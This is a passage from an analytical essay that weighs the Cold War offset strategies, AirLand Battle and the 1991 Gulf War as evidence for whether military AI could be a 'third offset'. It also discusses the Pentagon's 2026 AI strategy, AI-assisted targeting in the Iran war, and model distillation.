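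Nielsen's work is more detailed but has a similar gap. In her 2003 thesis, she traces a chain from a changing environment to leaders' decisions, then to military change, and finally to effectiveness. She studies the decisions and the changes but says plainly that she offers no independent evidence that the Army became more effective. Her 2010 study does not examine why the United States won in 1991 either. She also takes seriously the criticism that the Army, in preparing for war in Europe, abandoned what it had learned in Vietnam about fighting insurgents. Her research is strong evidence that Army officers designed the reforms, but much weaker evidence of what the reforms achieved in battle.

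### When the Army reorganized around a weapon

The Army had tried to rebuild itself around a new technology once before, during Eisenhower's New Look in the 1950s. Eisenhower's budgets favored nuclear weapons, and the Army's chief of staff, General Maxwell Taylor, wanted to give ground troops a part in a nuclear war. He pushed through the Pentomic division, a new type of division with five battle groups designed to fight on a battlefield where both sides used atomic weapons.

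Officers began to criticize the Pentomic division as soon as the first divisions had converted to it. The doctrine relied on technologies the Army did not yet have, and commanders had more subordinate units to control than before. By the early 1960s the Army had given up the design and gone back to more conventional divisions.

The Pentomic division's failure counts against determinism, because having nuclear weapons did not give the Army a workable way to fight with them. It is also a problem for the advocates, who usually say that an offset needs new technology together with new concepts and organization. The Pentomic division had all of these, but Taylor's concept was wrong, or at least much too early. DePuy and Starry, by contrast, wrote for weapons that existed or were nearly complete, and TRADOC could test in training whether units could carry out the doctrine in the manuals.

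Nielsen gives an example in which both sides had the same technology and organization made the difference. Before the Second World War, Germany had an early technical lead in radar, but its air defense forces used radar mainly as a substitute for human lookouts. Britain was behind in some respects, but it built a centrally directed air defense network around radar and used that network to win the Battle of Britain.

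Gallo (2018), in *Understanding Military Doctrinal Change During Peacetime*, counts five changes of Army doctrine from the end of the Second World War to 2001, only one of them in wartime. He considers the Pentomic doctrine, Active Defense and AirLand Battle fundamental changes in how the Army planned to fight. After comparing the Army with the Marine Corps, he concludes that no single cause explains doctrinal changes, but that they mostly begin with a changing threat.

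### The test of 1991

The United States used the weapons and the doctrine together in only one large war, against Iraq. A US-led coalition defeated the Iraqi army, then the world's fourth largest, in six weeks and with very few losses. Perry saw a "revolutionary advance" in American military capability. Admiral Bill Owens, later vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that systems and methods developed from the late 1970s through the late 1980s had made victory "inevitable". Army writers gave much of the credit to AirLand Battle.

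The Gulf War alone can't show whether technology or doctrine mattered more, because American forces had new weapons, doctrine and training all at once. Iraq was also much weaker than the Soviet Union. Gentile and colleagues cite later research that stressed the Iraqi army's structural weakness and the coalition's unity, leadership and supplies.

In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), the political scientist Stephen Biddle tried to separate the causes of the coalition's success in the 1991 Gulf War. He began with its losses, because almost everyone had expected the coalition to win but hardly anyone had expected it to lose so few troops. About 240 of its roughly 795,000 troops died in combat, fewer than one in 3,000. That was less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in its quick victory of 1967.

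Biddle then used a computer simulation to test how the Battle of 73 Easting would have gone under other conditions. In the real battle, a smaller force of American armored cavalry destroyed a brigade of Iraq's elite Republican Guard during a sandstorm. In some runs he took away American advantages such as thermal sights, which let gunners see through the blowing sand. In others he corrected Iraqi mistakes. The real defenders had not dug in their tanks properly, and their outposts had failed to warn them of the attack. Either kind of change made American losses much higher.

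He concluded that technology and the gap in skill had multiplied each other's effects. Thermal sights were so deadly because the Iraqi tanks were exposed, and the Iraqis' mistakes led to such heavy losses because the Americans could see the tanks from far away. If so, it makes little sense to ask what share of the victory was due to technology, since the weapons' value depended on who used them and against whom.

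Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts replied in *What the Gulf War Can (and Cannot) Tell Us About the Future of Warfare* (1997). They thought Biddle had given too little weight to the air campaign and doubted that a simulated ground battle could support such broad conclusions. The first objection is more damaging, because more than five weeks of bombing came before the ground attack. If the bombing had exhausted and demoralized the Iraqi crews, some of their apparent lack of skill was an effect of American weapons. Biddle answered in the same issue of *International Security* and still held that the explanation requires both skill and technology.

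Biddle's simulation is still better evidence than the victory itself, because it changes conditions that the real war left fixed. But it covers one battle, and its results depend on how well the model represents frightened or exhausted soldiers. It is good evidence that advanced weapons alone were not enough to produce such low losses. It doesn't show how the same forces would have done against the Soviet army, whose officers had trained for this kind of war.

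### Whether AirLand Battle was part of the offset

Advocates of the Third Offset reject the charge of technological determinism, and their stated views support them. Hagel and Welby both credited new operational concepts as well as technology, and Work said that technology is "never, never the final answer". Perry told Congress in 1978 that technology and production "are not ends in themselves", but means to goals that doctrine and strategy define.

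Their account of the history is less balanced than their principles. When Hagel described the 1970s to the Reagan forum, he named Brown, Perry, the LRRDPP and a list of weapons. He mentioned the concepts only broadly, without naming AirLand Battle, TRADOC or any general. His account showed which kinds of programs to fund, but not how the Army had learned to fight with the weapons it bought.

Advocates of the offset story can fix this problem by counting the AirLand Battle doctrine as part of the Second Offset. An article in War on the Rocks calls the doctrine the Army's contribution to the offset, and Gentile and colleagues describe the doctrine as "associated" with it. DeBiase goes further and defines the offset to include everything the Army did from the early 1970s to meet the Soviet threat in Europe, though he acknowledges that the term usually refers to the Pentagon's investments in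 technology.

The wider definition makes the story less determinist, but it also means that the Second Offset was not a single Pentagon strategy. The Army began its reforms before Perry arrived and had its own reasons for them, including the end of the draft and the damage from Vietnam. Gallo's finding that civilian intervention was neither necessary nor sufficient for changes in doctrine also suggests that the reforms did not depend on one Pentagon strategy.

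Starry did not see himself as carrying out Perry's plan. In a message to the general in charge of Army research, he complained that the Pentagon's research strategy was "marching to [Perry's] tune" and that no one in the military had spoken for or against it. He proposed joining what he called the "Perry Initiative" anyway, so that the Army could steer some of the money toward programs it had designed itself. Otherwise, he warned, the Army would get "another box of complicated junque that we can't train anyone to use".

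Under the narrower definition, the strategy was the work of Perry and his colleagues, but it doesn't account for the whole victory of 1991, because too much of that victory depended on tanks the Army had chosen for itself and crews it had trained at Fort Irwin. Starry's message suggests a more accurate description, in which two groups, one in the Pentagon's research offices and one in the Army, worked on the same Soviet problem and cooperated because each had something the other needed.

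## What the criticisms mean for calling AI the next offset

Work's label is still in use, although his initiative has ended. In September 2025 the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit chaired by Eric Schmidt with Work among its advisers, urged the United States to adopt a new offset strategy built on sensors, AI and autonomy. Lyons, Ryseff and colleagues (2025) argue in *Offset-X Evolved* that, "like its successful Cold War predecessors", the strategy would not demand unlimited resources.

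Official policy now uses offset reasoning without the word "offset" or the history behind it. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued an AI strategy in which Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first". He told them to invest in America's "core asymmetric advantages", including computing power, AI models, capital markets and data from two decades of military operations.

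### Two successes chosen afterwards

The argument from the offset lineage is that the United States has twice used technology to make up for a larger enemy, so it can do so again. Two cases would be thin evidence even if both were clear successes. But the Soviet Union never invaded Western Europe, so neither offset faced its most important test. The Strategist's *The ephemeral offset strategy* (2016), from an Australian think tank, calls the New Look arguably successful but adds that "one trial doesn't produce statistics". The United States did use the precision weapons in war in 1991, but against Iraq, which lacked the Soviet numbers that planners had wanted to offset.

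Writers do not even agree on whether the New Look worked. The German Marshall Fund's *Back to the Future* counts it as a failure because the Soviets matched American production of nuclear weapons. An article in Small Wars Journal says that it worked and cites the Warsaw Pact's response as proof. An essay in The Navalist casts doubt on this, since the Soviets built a larger arsenal and then put missiles in Cuba. (The essay says the missiles came less than a year after Eisenhower left office, but it was more than a year and a half.) Much of the disagreement is about what counts as success, since a policy can deter an invasion for some years and still lose its advantage later.

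The list also leaves out disappointments, such as the Pentomic division, which the Army designed for nuclear war and soon abandoned. Another is Future Combat Systems, which *Beyond the Third Offset* (Hasik, 2018) describes. From 2003 to 2009 the Army worked with Boeing and another contractor, SAIC, on 14 crewed and uncrewed systems joined by one communications network, which was meant to let commanders "see first, decide first, [and] act first". In June 2008 independent reviewers called the network's stability and its ability to grow "an unresolved technical challenge", and a year later Secretary of Defense Robert Gates canceled the program. The case is awkward for advocates of AI because the program's promise of faster decisions through a network closely resembles Work's.

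The number of successes in this small count depends heavily on which cases are listed. The scoring is only illustrative, and both of the advocates' claimed successes are counted as successes except where the table notes otherwise.

| Cases counted | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| New Look; precision weapons of the 1970s and 1980s | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| The same, plus the Pentomic division | 2 of 3 | 67% |
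| The same, plus Future Combat Systems | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| The same four, with the New Look scored as a failure | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| The same four, with the New Look scored as a success, plus Work's "90-division gamble" of the Second World War | 3 of 5 | 60% |

The conclusion depends on which cases are chosen, and chance alone could also produce the advocates' list of two successes. If every attempt had even odds, two attempts would both succeed 25 percent of the time. Four attempts would produce at least two successes about 69 percent of the time, and someone looking back could then pick two that succeeded.

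Advocates can object to the longer list too. The Pentomic division was part of the Army's response to the New Look, so listing both may count one policy twice. A canceled Army program is also much smaller than a national strategy. These objections are fair, but they show that the count needs a rule for what belongs in it, chosen before anyone looks at the outcomes. Hasik also suggests that AI-guided weapons may force the Army to disperse into "a new Pentomic formation", this time with communications good enough to control it. That makes scoring harder still, because some failures may only have been early.

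The offset story is therefore weak evidence about whether a third offset would succeed. AI may still matter a great deal in war, but the weakness of the analogy removes one reason to expect that. The case for AI then has to rest on what the technology does and who can use it.

### Turning better models into better forces

If doctrine and training mattered as much as weapons in 1991, a lead in AI models is not yet a military advantage. Critics made this point while Work was still in office. In *Think Bigger*, Jensen (2016) complained that the Pentagon was spending too much time on "exquisite technological capabilities" without a common idea of how to fight with them. Work had called for an "AirLand Battle 2.0" in a London speech in September 2015, but Hasik observes that in Brussels the following April, Work talked almost entirely about autonomy and AI.

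Several writers in 2026 thought the problem remained. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) argues that the American gap in military AI is institutional, not technological. *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, in The Cipher Brief, says that a slight lead in models means little to a military that needs years to absorb them. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, has said the Pentagon historically under-deployed AI.

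Hegseth accepts part of the criticism in his strategy. He wrote that an AI-first force must redesign its procedures and operational concepts as if AI had existed when they were created. Each service chief had to appoint an official to develop AI and warfighting concepts together. One of his seven leading projects, Swarm Forge, pairs elite combat units with technology companies to try out new ways of fighting.

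But he told the department to measure mostly speed and use. He wanted the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release, and he tied future funding mainly to how much people used each system and how it affected their missions. He listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". After Vietnam, the Army used tests to find out whether units could carry out its doctrine, so treating tests mainly as an obstacle contradicts the lesson of that period.

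Hegseth's defenders can reasonably reply that frequent trials by soldiers are a way of learning. The Army took thirteen years to get its doctrine roughly right after Vietnam, and no one can spend thirteen years on software that changes every few months. Jensen also wanted tactical units to develop concepts from the bottom up through experiments. But the department's ability to learn from its trials depends partly on people whose job is to look for problems, and it has few of them. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, found that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten positions in February 2026.

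At the end of that month, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Palantir's Maven system uses AI to help identify and process targets. It helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, Newsweek reported in November 2026 in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Work had wanted this kind of speed. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

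The cause is still disputed. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

Palantir's denial, if correct, does not weaken the argument about organization, because it would mean that the failure lay with the people who kept the target records or those who had to check them. A faster system leaves people less time to catch an outdated record. But analysts cannot judge from one terrible strike whether Maven made targeting less accurate. They would need the number of mistaken strikes in the whole campaign and a comparison with earlier wars. The Iran war is good evidence that AI can speed up targeting, and it also shows why speed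 alone is a poor measure of success.

### Who controls the technology

In *Technology strategy then and now*, published in October 2014, a few weeks before Hagel announced the initiative, FitzGerald (2014) argued that the United States no longer had unique access to the technologies it needed. He compared the new LRRDPP with the 1970s original, whose technology panel had recognized the worry that the Soviets would copy smart weapons but trusted in America's "superior competitive and creative capability". FitzGerald thought this assumption now held for only a few technologies, such as electromagnetic guns. The Pentagon could neither control the development of most others nor stop their spread, so any advantage would be briefer. He supported a new planning program but doubted that a single offset strategy should guide it.

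His figure for worldwide research spending, $88.7 trillion, can't be right, because it exceeds what the whole world economy produced in a year, but his main point doesn't depend on it. His more interesting finding is that the trend had already begun by the 1970s. The 1970s study reported that pocket calculators used more advanced circuits than much of the Pentagon's newest equipment, and attributed this to government and contractor management. Commercial companies were ahead of the military in some areas even then, yet the Pentagon still built a generation of weapons that its main rival could not match. Commercial leadership alone therefore doesn't rule out an offset. The important difference is that China takes part in the commercial economy, which the Soviet Union largely stood outside.

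Hasik made this argument about AI in particular. He accepted that software was one of America's most competitive industries but asked whether it would remain ahead of China's, since companies in both countries could draw on the same commercial technology. In December 2015 a writer on the blog Duck of Minerva had gone further, arguing that AI, unlike thermonuclear warheads, required materials and knowledge that were easy to obtain.

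By late 2026 the critics were mostly right about the knowledge needed for AI but wrong about the materials, because the most capable models need enormous computing power. Hegseth can point to hundreds of billions of dollars in private American investment. But rivals can benefit from that investment without matching it, by training their own models on the outputs of stronger ones, a process called distillation. Elbaum (2026) warns in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that adversaries can copy much of what matters from the public models underneath the Pentagon's systems without breaking into those systems.

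How much distillation has helped China is uncertain. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, November 2026) cites one unnamed American official who said officials in Washington see it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The official's view suits a government that wants to restrict the practice. Either way, Hegseth's 30-day rule limits the advantage the models themselves can give. It gets American forces the best products on the market quickly, but other people can use and study those products and learn from their outputs.

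The Pentagon's lead in data might last longer. Hegseth wrote that no other military could replicate the operational data that American forces gathered over two decades. But much of this data came from Iraq and Afghanistan, and the lessons of those wars "are quickly losing relevance", Schmidt and Ylli Bajraktari, the president of the Special Competitive Studies Project, wrote in their introduction to *Offset-X Evolved*. Data about insurgents may not be much use against the Chinese navy, even if no other military has it.

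Advocates have largely conceded the point about lasting control. Schmidt and Bajraktari wrote that many innovations no longer bring "lengthy or enduring advantages", and that the side that adapts fastest will win. Earlier, Work had said that competitors would follow quickly. This is a reasonable theory of military competition, but it changes what "offset" means. Under Welby's definition, the United States moves the contest to an area where it has a large advantage that it can keep. If the advantage is the ability to adapt, it comes more from the armed forces and their suppliers than from AI, and the United States has to show that it adapts faster than China.

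### What AI would offset

Each Cold War policy answered a fairly clear question. According to an essay from the Hoover Institution, the first question was how to make defense affordable and the second was how to find a substitute for nuclear weapons, but the Third Offset had no such question and was only "a set of technology investments". The problem had also changed, because China has precision weapons and sensor networks as well as large numbers of missiles and ships, and it would fight near its own territory.

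AI may not make up for all of these. Hasik agreed that software could speed up decisions during a missile attack. But a ship carries a limited number of interceptors, which often cost more than the missiles they stop, and faster decisions don't give it more of them. He thought lasers or electromagnetic guns, if they ever worked well, would fit the idea of an offset better because they would make each interception cheap.

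He also asked "who is offsetting whom". American expeditions depend on ports, airfields, aircraft carriers and huge stocks of supplies, all of which make good targets. If AI helps everyone's weapons find concentrated forces, China could gain more from it than the United States. He cites HMS Dreadnought, the battleship Britain launched in 1906, as a warning. It made all existing battleships obsolete, including Britain's own, which almost gave Germany a chance to catch up. Jensen uses the same ship to argue that a technical breakthrough can start an arms race instead of strengthening deterrence.

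The most dismissive critics think there was nothing to offset. In *The third offset strategy: A misleading slogan* (2017), Lawrence Korb and a co-author concluded that the United States did not need an offset to stay ahead, and that the term was an excuse to raise defense spending. The budget figures only modestly support the claim about spending. The Duck of Minerva essay put the planned request for the new technologies at $12 billion to $15 billion, in a defense budget of about $550 billion. That is a large sum, but under three percent of the total. The slogan could still have helped protect the rest of the budget, though these figures don't show that it did.

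Bajraktari gives the fullest reply to the claim that an offset was unnecessary. He served under Work at the Pentagon, so he is defending a project he helped run. In Manea (2025), *Interview with Ylli Bajraktari*, he explains why a country can be stronger overall and still be in trouble. Before the 1991 war, the United States spent months assembling troops and supplies in Saudi Arabia, and Iraq could do little to stop it. An enemy with accurate long-range missiles would attack the buildup. Rough equality in precision weapons therefore favors the side that is already there over the side that has to cross an ocean. A rival might also believe it could seize territory before American forces arrived, which would make war more likely.

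This gives the Third Offset the clear purpose of overcoming China's advantages in position and numbers by finding and destroying an attacking force before it could succeed. Bajraktari thinks the technologies Work chose are still the right ones, and that the task is to field them in quantity. He cites Replicator, a program to buy thousands of cheap autonomous systems, and Hellscape, a plan to fill the Taiwan Strait with them. If the United States can't match China ship for ship, it can build many cheap, expendable machines and force China to defend expensive ships against them. He also says the armed services have developed concepts to go with the technology, such as the Air Force's practice of operating from scattered bases.

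Bajraktari answers Korb well and partly answers Hasik. AI does not have to protect every American ship if it can help sink an invasion fleet. But his plan needs a great many drones, and Lyons and colleagues acknowledge that China is the leading producer and exporter of them. Scharre (2026) concluded after the fighting with Iran that the United States would have no advantage in drones or AI like the one it once had in stealth and precision weapons. That conclusion is too strong for AI models, in which American companies still lead, but reasonable for cheap drones. By relying on drones, the United States would move the competition to an area where China is strong.

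The outcome would depend heavily on the mission. Lyons and colleagues say the modern battlefield mostly favors defenders, since sensors make it hard to gather a force unseen. That would help Taiwan against a fleet crossing the strait. But they also describe how the Houthis in Yemen attacked the destroyer USS Carney in October 2023 with missiles and drones that were much cheaper than the interceptors. American ships sailing toward Taiwan could be in the Carney's position.

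Hasik proposes a different answer to the problem of distance. The United States could use geography to its advantage by blockading China's sea trade from far away, beyond the reach of most Chinese missiles. He points out that this would also be an offset strategy, "just not a technological one". A slow blockade might not save Taiwan from a quick invasion, but the proposal shows that the United States could need an offset without needing AI.

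### What the Third Offset changed

The RAND history judges the initiative by three standards: whether it offset Chinese and Russian capabilities, whether its ideas entered the 2018 National Defense Strategy, and whether it brought the Pentagon closer to Silicon Valley. Gentile and colleagues found that during its short life the initiative produced no set of capabilities that offset those of either country, and they thought it too early to say whether it ever would. They considered it a success by the other two standards.

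The Pentagon's work with Silicon Valley shows how both verdicts can be true. In 2015 it opened an office there, the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, to buy from companies that did not normally sell to it. A project for Navy SEALs produced a small drone that could enter a building and map the rooms before anyone went in. The contract cost $1.5 million and delivered the technology within months. The drone was not an answer to Chinese missiles, but Raj Shah, who ran the office, said the real value was in showing the Pentagon that it could buy things differently.

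The influence on strategy was broader. When Work began, it was still somewhat heretical in the Pentagon to describe China and Russia as adversaries or strategic competitors. The 2018 strategy named competition between states, not terrorism, as the main concern of American national security and listed AI and autonomy among the important technologies. Elbridge Colby, a former Pentagon strategy official, told the RAND team that the department "could not have had" that document without the Third Offset.

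This evidence comes largely from people who took part. Gentile and colleagues relied heavily on interviews with them and admit that nobody can show a direct link between Work's efforts and the 2018 strategy. China's own behavior might have changed minds without him. Still, Kathryn Harris, who worked on the initiative, traces the Joint AI Center to a briefing on AI that Work's panel gave his successor. The Pentagon later folded that center into its Chief Digital and AI Office, which it renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). Officials said the mission had not changed.
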